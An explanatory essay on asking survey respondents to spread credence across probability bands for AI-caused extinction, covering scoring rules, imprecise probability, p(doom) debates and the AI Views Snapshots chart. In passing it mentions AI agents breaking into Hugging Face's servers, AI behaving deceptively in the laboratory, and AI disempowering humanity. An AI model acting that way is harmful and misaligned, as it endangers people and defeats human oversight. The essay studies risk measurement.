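# Asking for credence across ranges of probability in surveys of AI risk

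## What it means to spread credence over probabilities

Surveys of AI risk measure how probable people think it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. Most survey designers ask either a yes-or-no question about whether such a catastrophe is likely or for a single percentage, called a point probability. Much more rarely, they list several possible probabilities, or bands such as "1 to 10%", and ask each respondent to divide 100% of their credence (strength of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) among the options. The result is a spread, which statisticians and philosophers call a second-order probability distribution because it assigns probabilities to probabilities.

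Researchers already disagreed in the 1980s about whether it makes sense to spread credence over probabilities. People building early AI systems had to decide whether a program should attach a measure of confidence to each probability, and some doubted that such a measure meant anything. Much the same doubts apply to questionnaires that ask for credence across ranges of probability.

### One respondent, three questions

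Take an invented respondent, B, and the question of whether AI will cause human extinction this century. Here is B's spread, with one number near the middle of each band standing in for the whole band:

| Band | B's credence | Midpoint | Credence × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 to 10% | 60% | 5% | 3.00% |
| 10 to 50% | 25% | 30% | 7.50% |
| Over 50% | 5% | 75% | 3.75% |
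| Total | 100% | | 14.30% |

If a pollster asks B whether extinction is likely, B can easily say no, because only 5% of B's credence is on probabilities above 50%. If the pollster asks for a single number, B has to choose how to summarise the spread without being told how. B might say 5%, the middle of the band B favours most, or 14%, the mean of the spread. Both answers are honest, though the second is nearly three times the first.

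The mean comes from multiplying each probability by the credence on it and adding up:

mean = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Here each p is one of the listed probabilities, each q is the credence the respondent puts on it, and the q's sum to 1. The mean is easy to miscalculate. A commenter on *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts a quarter of his belief on 0.40 and three quarters on 0.60 and reports a mean of 0.45, but the correct mean is 0.55.

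Most of B's 14.3% comes from the two upper bands, which B thinks improbable. They hold 30% of the credence but supply 11.25 of the 14.3 percentage points. The mean also depends heavily on the use of midpoints. It would be 5.6% if the probabilities B had in mind all lay at the bottom edges of their bands, and 23.6% if they all lay at the top edges. Anyone who publishes a mean from banded answers should therefore publish the midpoints too.

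*Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2013) models answers to questions about longevity in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people. The model is based on the "modal response hypothesis", which treats an answer of 0%, 50% or 100% as a sign that the person is very unsure of the probability. An answer of 50% on AI extinction could likewise come from someone who has weighed the matter and concluded that the probability is 50%, or from someone with hardly any idea, and the two can't be distinguished from that number alone.

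### Outcomes, dates and ranges

People easily confuse a spread over probabilities with a distribution over things that might happen. Extinction this century has only two possible outcomes, so B's 14.3% credence that it happens determines the whole distribution, leaving 85.7% against. In a distribution over dates, B would put some credence on extinction in the 2030s, some on the 2040s, and so on. A distribution over quantities might cover the number of deaths. In each case, the actual outcome eventually becomes known, and a scorer can check how much credence the respondent had placed on it.

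Nobody can check a spread over probabilities that way, at least for a single event. In the 1987 workshop paper *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl observes that once we see whether the event happens, its probability becomes one or zero. A century without an extinction would not show whether 3% or 30% was the right figure beforehand.

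B could also have answered with a bare range, "somewhere between 1 and 50%". This is an imprecise probability, a belief stated as a range with no weights inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the usual model, in which a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. Each function gives an event a precise probability, and the lowest and highest of these mark the ends of the range. The functions have no weights, not even equal ones, so the range has no mean. Someone who reports B's answer as 25.5%, the middle of the range, has added weights that B never gave.

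One argument for leaving the weights out is that a range alone can distinguish knowledge from ignorance. A person who knows that a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about a coin may both say 50% for heads. With ranges, the first person can answer exactly 50% and the second 0 to 100%. A spread can also separate the two, but only if the person can give a weight to every possible bias, and sometimes there's nothing to base the weights on. They would be mostly arbitrary in an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and the question is how strongly one should believe that the next object will be toothpaste.

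Ranges can also explain a pattern of choices that single probabilities cannot. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". For someone who maximises expected winnings, the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue. The second implies that blue and yellow together are more probable than red and yellow together, so blue is more probable than red, which contradicts the first. Spreading credence over several probabilities doesn't remove the contradiction if the person bets at the mean, because the mean is a single probability for each colour. Someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3 can explain both preferences as a dislike of betting on unknown odds.

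Ranges have drawbacks too. A person who starts from "0 to 100%" can't learn from evidence. Suppose some evidence is four times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. The committee member at 20% moves to 50%, the one at 50% moves to 80%, the members at 0 and 100% stay where they are, and the range still runs from 0 to 100%. A spread of credence over the same probabilities would shift upwards. Ranges are also hard to act on when their two ends favour different choices, though defenders of imprecise probability reply that some situations are like that and a model of belief should be able to represent them.

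The most obvious way to collect a range in a survey is to ask for a lower and an upper bound. Smithson, in *Elicitation*, calls this problematic because respondents have no criterion for setting the bounds. B, for example, puts 60% credence in "1 to 10%", 85% in "1 to 50%" and 95% in "under 50%", and could give any of the three as "my range". A reader would take the first for a fairly definite opinion and the last for a very loose one.

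### The number B is unsure of

If B spreads credence over several probabilities, there should be some correct probability that B is unsure about. People who use spreads mean at least four different things by "correct probability".

The probabilities could be physical chances, which are features of the world like the bias of a coin. Pearl's example is a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Someone might put 80% on its being fair, 10% on a 0.6 chance of heads and 10% on a 0.4 chance. The mean chance of heads is 0.5, the same as for an ordinary coin, but the credence is about a real property of the coin, which enough tosses would reveal. Extinction this century can't be tested by repeated trials. Defining a second-order probability by frequencies would require counting how often a given frequency occurs, which Pearl thought hopeless. One of the LessWrong commenters goes further and calls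 it a "type error" to ask how uncertain someone is about their own 0.6, unless that uncertainty is about something in the world.

Pearl's answer, which he took from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, is that being unsure of a probability means being aware of other things that may well be true and would change the probability a lot if they were. He gives the case of a defective machine that makes 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The chance of heads on the first toss of one of these coins is 50%, but nobody would feel confident in that figure. If the coin then lands once tails and once heads, it must be fair, and we can be confident that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. For B, the uncertainty might be about whether engineers find a way to keep very capable AI systems under control, or whether governments manage to slow their development. Each of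 these has a probability, and each would change B's figure for extinction.

The spread now depends on which contingencies B counts. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread without changing the mean. At the extreme, B could count the outcome itself, and would then put 14.3% of credence on a probability of 100% and 85.7% on a probability of 0%. Pearl tried to prevent this by excluding consequences of the event. For example, a hidden bell that rings only if a coin lands heads shouldn't make anyone less sure that the coin is fair. Excluding the bell seems right, but B must still decide which of many causes to count.

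B may instead be unsure what the existing evidence supports. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* defines second-order uncertainty this way, as an analyst's belief about the chances that the "right" estimate on the available evidence is 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. The LessWrong post describes a similar idea, a prediction of what probability an ideal reasoner would assign. This uncertainty need not involve any future event, because B can have every relevant paper and still doubt that B has weighed them properly.

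The probability in question could also be the number that B would reach after more work. *Second-order probabilities and belief functions* (Baron, 1987) treats the "true" probability as the value a person would assign if certain information were available, whether from reflection, calculation, other people or ordinary evidence. This is the most concrete of the readings, since B could in principle do the work and find out the number. But B's answer depends heavily on how much work B imagines, since an afternoon's thought might move B's probability by a few percentage points and ten years of research might move it by fifty.

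What B could learn also differs from what B will learn. Pearl discusses a patient at a specialist clinic who has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. Before the doctor has asked any questions, that figure is shaky, but afterwards the same 10% may be firm enough to act on. Now suppose the patient refuses to answer. The doctor can be certain that questioning won't change the 10%, but that doesn't make the doctor any surer of the figure. So a respondent shouldn't give a narrow spread just because they expect to hear nothing new about AI risk.

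Finally, B may be thinking of the numbers that informed people could reasonably hold. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that in spring 2011 American officials gave estimates from 30 or 40% up to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing. Those figures came from different people, and the width of the range doesn't show how sure each of them was. In their work on analytic confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser list "range of reasonable opinion" as one kind of confidence, and they measure it by the analyst's uncertainty about the right estimate. A wide range of reasonable opinion often goes with such uncertainty, but it doesn't have to. B might think that well-informed people can defend anything from 0.1% to 90% and still be fairly settled on what the evidence supports.

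Suppose a questionnaire asks B to spread credence over "the probability of extinction from AI" and gives no further detail. B and the figures below are invented, and the top row repeats the earlier spread. The same person could hold all three spreads on the same day.

| What B takes "the probability" to mean | Under 1% | 1 to 10% | 10 to 50% | Over 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figure that today's evidence supports | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 14.3% |
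| A physical chance, which B suspects is either tiny or large | 70% | 9% | 5% | 16% | 14.3% |
| B's own figure after a weekend of further reading | 10% | 51% | 39% | 0% | 14.3% |

B's credence on "over 50%" ranges from 0% to 16% across the rows, while B's probability of extinction stays at 14.3%. The means agree because, in each row, B would adopt a number on learning that it was the true one. When that condition holds, B's present probability must equal the mean of the spread, a result that a commenter on the LessWrong post traces to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. (Whether the rest of the spread matters once the mean is known is a separate question.) The condition fails when the spread is over numbers that informed people could hold. Learning that a sensible person might say 40% gives B no reason to move to 40%, so the mean of such a spread can be well away from 14.3%.

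Ambiguity in the question causes more trouble when a survey has many respondents, because they may interpret it differently. One respondent might take it to be about objective chances and put most of their credence near 0% and 100%. Another might take it to be about what their estimate would be after a weekend of reading, and put most of their credence in a narrow range. An analyst who compares the two answers would see a disagreement about AI that may not exist.

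Designers could prevent much of this by adding a one-sentence definition, and some evidence suggests that respondents would follow it. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested three kinds of confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how far new information might move the estimate. National security professionals recruited through the National War College responded to each of the three separately when they judged high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, novices from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk consistently told the three apart when making political forecasts. Neither experiment dealt with AI. Political forecasts are also usually resolved within a few years, so a question about the whole century may be harder.

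## The argument over a single number for AI doom

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. The BBC programme Newsnight later asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about this figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, as NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

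People call such a figure a p(doom), and its details easily get lost. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hubinger was worried about future superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and he rated the risk from present chatbots as low. A week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the 10% lent authority to a wild claim, and restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger's estimate covered the decade to 2036. People also use "doom" for different events. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. So it's hard to compare the 10 to 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives for a catastrophic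 outcome with the 99.99% given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Hinton's own answers are hard to reduce to one number. He told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. A month earlier he had told CNN that the risk was 10 to 20%, but also that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports, which suggests that his credence is spread widely. In October he answered Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something very serious could happen, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of his interview with the Guardian. He said that nobody would get into a car that had a 10%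 chance of rolling over. A pollster who recorded "10 to 20%" as Hinton's credence might therefore be mistaking a warning for an estimate.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Two years earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, but they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that a bare number isn't one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and users to guard against a speculative risk.

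Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster might persuade a sceptic in three ways. The most familiar is to count past cases. Car insurers do this well, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they treat as similar. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

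A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact that threatens humanity, even though nobody has recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and governance, so estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy).

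We can't practically use a track record to decide whose judgement to trust, because it would take too many forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and a rival who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that showing the rival is worse would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule (the logarithmic score) and a trillion under another (the Brier score). These totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels out, and a rough calculation gives something like 100,000 forecasts under either rule. Even that would take 27 years at ten forecasts a day.

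Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Politicians may then misread the estimates. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a p(doom) about a thousand times lower.

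They reissued the essay in 2026, after the September headlines. In the new preface they write that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and that they generally favour quantitative forecasts. Narayanan advises a long-running panel of AI forecasters. They are warning policymakers, who may assume that a percentage came from a validated model.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian basics. This seems unfair, since they accept probabilities for unique events. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, has a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that numbers make people accountable, because others can check who keeps getting AI progress right. That's true of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think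 worth forecasting, but it doesn't extend easily to extinction. A reader commenting under the essay raises an objection that is harder to answer, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also dislikes p(doom), but not because he thinks the danger is unknown. In remarks that a LessWrong user collected in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that the useful quantity is the probability of doom given a particular action. He adds that two people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, that most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful figure, and that forcing an intuition into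 numbers may damage it. In practice, he thinks, people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

His point about actions matters a great deal for surveys, because B's 14.3% from the previous section might assume that governments do nothing, or it might already include B's hope that they will act. The mathematician Gowers (2026) avoids this difficulty in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He says he doesn't know how worried to be, but that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This claim about the difference an action makes requires a guess at the size of the reduction but not at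 the total risk, since the expected number of lives saved is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%.

Asking for a spread of probabilities would do little to address Yudkowsky's worry about models. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but never thought seriously about whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Replacing their forecast with a full distribution would not have prepared them any better. Similarly, two people who both put 60% credence on the range "1 to 10%" could have quite different catastrophes in mind.

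### Acting on rough numbers

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends acting on rough probabilities. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had called for less talk of an AI doomsday, but he takes up much the same objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raised a year later. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

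Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the matter, and the launch decision couldn't wait for them. Price thinks that people who manage risks often have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from expert opinion, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

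For AI, he suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By this standard, even a one-in-a-million risk would be ten times too high, so the argument over whether p(doom) is 10% or 1% hardly matters.

Price, Narayanan and Kapoor all think the burden of proof is unequal, but they place it on different people. Price puts it on anyone who would dismiss the risk, because a mistaken dismissal could kill eight billion people, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who would restrict what others may do. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Price is asking people to take the risk seriously and Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly resisting limits on AI development. Someone could accept a very low bar for research and monitoring and a much higher one for a ban.

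Price's reply to an objection known as Pascal's mugging is weaker. The objection is that a big enough imagined disaster could justify almost anything, however improbable the disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities.

### Why the outcome can't separate equal means

One possible remedy is to replace the single number with a spread. Suppose two more invented people, C and D, differ in their spreads: C is sure that the probability of extinction is 10%, while D is split evenly between 1% and 19%. Both spreads have a mean of 10%. If C and D care only about their expected winnings or score, neither bets nor scores on a one-off event can tell them apart.

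Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the event happens. Write q for the credence on each probability p, and m for the mean of the spread:

expected payout = q₁(100p₁) + q₂(100p₂) + … = 100m

A fair price is therefore £10 for C and for D. (With extinction the bet is imaginary, since, as *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* (2026) points out, betting can't define credence in an apocalypse.)

Scores work the same way. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Averaging over the spread gives

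expected score = m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r² = (r − m)² + m(1 − m)

The right-hand side is smallest when r equals m. So C and D both do best by answering 10%, and both expect a score of 0.09.

It doesn't help to ask for the whole spread and score that. Suppose a respondent hands in some answer R, which could be a complete histogram. Any scoring scheme has to assign one score to R if the event happens, S(R, 1), and one if it doesn't, S(R, 0). The respondent expects

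m × S(R, 1) + (1 − m) × S(R, 0)

and the separate p's have dropped out. Whichever histogram is best for C is also best for D, so no scheme of this kind can give C a reason to report a narrow spread and D a reason to report a wide one. Nor could the outcome show afterwards which of them was right, since both gave it the same probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor note in a footnote that scoring rules assume a forecaster's belief is a single value. Under these rules, someone whose belief is a range does best by reporting its mean, even if the median is closer to what we'd call the person's true belief. B's median is between 1 and 10%, but B would do best by answering 14.3%.

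All this applies to a single event. If two events shared the same unknown probability and were otherwise independent, C would give a 1% chance of both happening and D would give 1.81%, so enough repetitions would distinguish them. Extinction can't be repeated, but there could be many smaller AI disasters. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. He suggests that we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which we can observe. The smaller losses would help test a spread of probabilities for extinction only if mostly the same unknowns determined both risks.

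### What new evidence does to C and D

C and D respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a research finding is four times as probable if the right figure is 19% as it is if the right figure is 1%. D's even weights become 80% and 20%, and D's new mean is 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 1% = 15.4%. C's estimate stays the same because C has no credence on any other figure.

| | C's probability | D's probability |
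|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 10% | 10% |
| After a finding that favours 19% by 4 to 1 | 10% | 15.4% |
| After a finding that favours 1% by 4 to 1 | 10% | 4.6% |

C's 10% is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. Friedman and Zeckhauser measure roughly the opposite, responsiveness to new information, and explain that it can vary independently of the probability itself.

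The difference affects what C and D should do, and a survey that recorded only "10%" for each of them would miss it. Suppose that a safety measure would remove the risk completely but have side effects as bad as a 12% chance of extinction. At 10%, neither of them should adopt it. Suppose also that, before they decide, they could see a study that will produce one of the two findings in the table. The result would not change C's decision, so the study has no value to C. After the unfavourable finding, D would adopt the measure, avoiding a 15.4% risk in exchange for harm equivalent to a 12% risk, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. D expects that finding half the time, so the study is worth as much to D as a cut of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of extinction.

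A narrow spread may come from long study or from stubbornness. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI news (not the Narayanan of the 2024 essay). Narayanan puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. Shapira asks whether Narayanan can imagine a far more shocking incident that would make him think doom could be real. Narayanan answers that he expects much crazier things to happen but still rules out the death of all humans. No finding of the kind in the table, however strong, can change the estimate of someone who puts all their credence on 0%.

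D's wide spread has a limitation too, because D's estimate moves only if the evidence discriminates between 1% and 19%. A commenter on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a LessWrong post about how a p(doom) differs from an engineer's figure for a bridge collapse, explains that today's evidence can't favour either of two theories if both predict exactly what we see today. One might be a theory on which AI deceives and destroys us, and the other a theory on which institutions keep it safe. D would then stay at 10% however much of that evidence D read. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that we are in roughly this position, and note that few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament despite being paid to persuade each other. It would therefore be sensible to ask respondents which findings would change their answer, and whether anyone could obtain them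 soon, before using a wide spread as an argument for research.

### Disliking unknown odds

The argument from equal means assumed that D treats an even split between 1% and 19% the same as a plain 10%, but many people don't. In Ellsberg's urn, they prefer to bet on the colour whose proportion they know. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

In one simple model, D values the £100 ticket at £1 if the probability is 1% and £19 if it is 19%. D then averages the square roots of these amounts and squares the result, which gives the lower amount extra weight. D would therefore pay £7.18 for the ticket, while C would pay £10. For the opposite ticket, which pays £100 if the event doesn't happen, D would pay £89.77 and C £90. D's two prices add up to £96.95, although anyone who holds both tickets is certain to receive £100. An observer could therefore use these prices to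 tell C from D before the outcome is known.

A low price for one ticket proves little by itself, because D might think the event less probable. In *Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs*, the economists Bose and Daripa (2017) try to separate the probabilities that a person considers possible from the weights the person puts on them. They look at how a bet's certainty equivalent (the sure payment that the person values as much as the bet) changes as the prizes change.

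The square-root model illustrates why changing the prizes helps. A ticket pays one prize if the event happens and another if it doesn't. When the prizes are equal, a small increase in the "happens" prize is worth 10p in the pound to both C and D, which reveals the mean. When the "doesn't happen" prize is zero, the same increase is still worth 10p in the pound to C but only about 7p to D. Bose and Daripa prove more generally that changes in two different directions combine the probabilities and the weights in different ways, which is enough to recover both uniquely. They also design the payments so that truthful reporting is the only best strategy.

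The method can't work on someone who is neutral about unknown odds, because that person's certainty equivalents depend only on the mean. It is also a theoretical result about bets that somebody can pay out, so a survey designer couldn't apply it directly to extinction. It does establish that choices can reveal a spread, which partly answers anyone who thinks second-order beliefs are meaningless.

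Ambiguity aversion can also lead two people with the same mean to want different policies. Under the square-root rule, if each had £100 and would lose it all if the event happened, D would pay £10.23 to remove the risk and C would pay £10. Whether a government should pay extra for this reason is debatable. The effects of restricting AI may be as uncertain as the risk, and an official who dislikes unknown odds would have to count that against the restriction.

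### Does a spread answer Narayanan and Kapoor?

Asking for credence across ranges partly answers critics of a single number. They complain that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", and D's split between 1% and 19% is clearly not a precise measurement. They also want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of possible estimates, which requires knowing how wide the range is. But a range without weights would be enough for that.

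Their main complaint is that the numbers have no basis, and a spread seems to make this problem worse. B has to make three separate judgements to fill in the four bands (the fourth follows from the total of 100%), but only one to give a p(doom). If B has no past cases or theory to support 14%, B has none to support putting 60% on "1 to 10%" rather than 45%. Yet moving those 15 points up to the next band would raise B's mean from 14.3% to about 18%.

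Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making this argument. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that anyone assessing a risk must allow for the chance that the assessment is wrong. They agree, but point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so the allowance has to be another guess. The weights in a spread are guesses of the same kind. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) contrasts AI risk with Covid, where epidemiologists could put data on hospital admissions into models and test the results against actual deaths. Researchers may know that a current AI model behaves deceptively in the laboratory, but no model connects that finding to a "15% chance of extinction". Dividing the 15% into bands wouldn't supply that connection.

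So legislators shouldn't give the weights any more authority than they give a p(doom). The weights still help describe what people think, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as academic work. A spread can show whether a respondent who says 10% has settled on it or could easily be persuaded to say 15%. If the aim is to justify a policy, respondents would do better to explain their bands, since Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to set out their process and evidence. D could say what would have to be true about AI for 19% to be the right figure, and a policymaker could then ask whether anyone has evidence of it. Lohn, by contrast, proposes recording evidence for, evidence against and ignorance separately, without probabilities.

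## The "AI Views Snapshots" chart of 2023

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger, the communications lead at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a blank chart on which people could mark their views about AI. In the note that came with the chart, *AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger, 2023), he complained that arguments about AI risk on Twitter tended to be about which tribe a person belonged to, such as doomers or accelerationists. He thought they would go better with "more concrete claims, details, and probabilities".

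Bensinger lists twelve claims instead of asking for a p(doom). Each claim has a row of five columns, which Wood (2023), in *Transcendent questions on the future of AI*, describes as below 1%, around 10%, around 50%, around 90% and above 99%. A respondent can mark more than one column in a row. The extra marks record what the respondent thinks of other people's answers, so they don't give a range for the respondent's own credence, although they look like one.

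Most of the claims are about "STEM+ AI", Bensinger's term for AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever else it can do. (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, likes this starting point because people discussing "artificial general intelligence" so often get stuck on what the phrase means.

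### Twelve claims and one person's answers

One LessWrong commenter couldn't edit a spreadsheet version of the chart and responded to all twelve claims in prose instead. The commenter later withdrew the comment, having already filled in a chart, but the prose is easier to interpret than coloured marks. The table paraphrases the claims and the answers.

| Claim | Commenter's own probability | What a reasonable person could hold, in the commenter's view |
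|---|---|---|
| It is physically impossible ever to build STEM+ AI | Under 1% | Nothing higher |
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 | Taken from another post's model | Not stated |
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2100 | Taken from the same model | Not stated |
| Within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will be able to disempower humanity | Towards the low end of 1 to 50% | Many answers |
| Within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will disempower humanity | Under 1% | Up to about 10% |
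| The first AI to reach STEM+ level will disempower humanity within three months | Almost certainly under 1% | Nothing higher, without unrealistic assumptions |
| If AI wipes out humanity and colonises the universe, the future will go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better | Not stated | Almost anything |
| With enough technical knowledge, humanity could build vastly superhuman AIs that reliably do good | Over 99% | Not stated |
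| Researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem to keep anyone from building world-endangering AI | Over 99% | 50% or more |
| Technical research does more than policy work to prevent AI catastrophes | A wide range, below 50% | Not stated |
| Governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably | 10 to 90% | Not stated |
| Never building STEM+ AI would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy | From far below 1% up to 40% | Not stated |

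The claims about disempowerment assume that somebody builds STEM+ AI, so getting an overall figure means multiplying the two probabilities. Someone who puts 90% on STEM+ AI by 2100 and 10% on disempowerment within ten years of it gives the whole sequence a probability of about 9%. So does someone who puts 10% on STEM+ AI and 90% on disempowerment. If both treat disempowerment as doom and ignore other routes to it, they have the same p(doom), but they disagree sharply about how likely STEM+ AI is and how dangerous it would be. Yudkowsky's complaint that one number can hide very different models applies less to this chart, because it keeps the two steps separate.

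Wood particularly admires the separation of what AIs could do from what they would do. This separation also lets readers check answers for consistency, because a respondent's probability that AIs will disempower humanity within ten years should never exceed their probability that AIs will be able to.

The columns are coarse. In odds, 1% is 1 to 99, 10% is 1 to 9 and 50% is 1 to 1, so each step to the right multiplies the odds by roughly ten. These steps separate 1% from 10% well, but someone at 25% has to pick a column arbitrarily, because odds of 1 to 3 are three times the odds at 10% and a third of the odds at 50%. The bottom column is coarser still, since it includes both 0.9% and one in a billion. Price's aviation standard, one in 10 million, falls between those two, so on his view only some of the people in that column should be alarmed.

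### Two kinds of mark

The key to the chart's marks is part of the image. The description below is based on Wood's account and respondents' explanations of their answers, neither of which gives the meaning of each colour. Respondents give their own probability for each claim. They also show which probabilities they think other people could hold while still being "reasonable and informed", a phrase one respondent quotes.

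Here is how the commenter in the table would fill in the row on whether AIs will disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI:

| | Below 1% | Around 10% | Around 50% | Around 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's own answer | Yes | | | | |
| A reasonable person could hold this | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The commenter was "confident that 10% probability is wrong" but could imagine a reasonable person believing it. The commenter wrote that a reasonable person could not believe "10-90%+", which presumably means anything above 10%. The commenter thought that alignment is very easy, that intelligence "isn't magic" and that regulation would constrain AI. Someone who doubted one of these claims might reasonably arrive at 10%.

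An analyst who read the two acceptable columns as a spread would badly misjudge this commenter's view. Splitting 100% evenly between them, with 0.5% standing in for "below 1%", gives a mean of 5.25%, while the commenter's own figure is under 1%. If the commenter did have a spread over just those two values, the weight on 10% could be at most about 5% to keep the mean under 1%, and it might well be zero. The marks don't show what the weight is, because calling a view reasonable doesn't commit anyone to giving it a particular weight.

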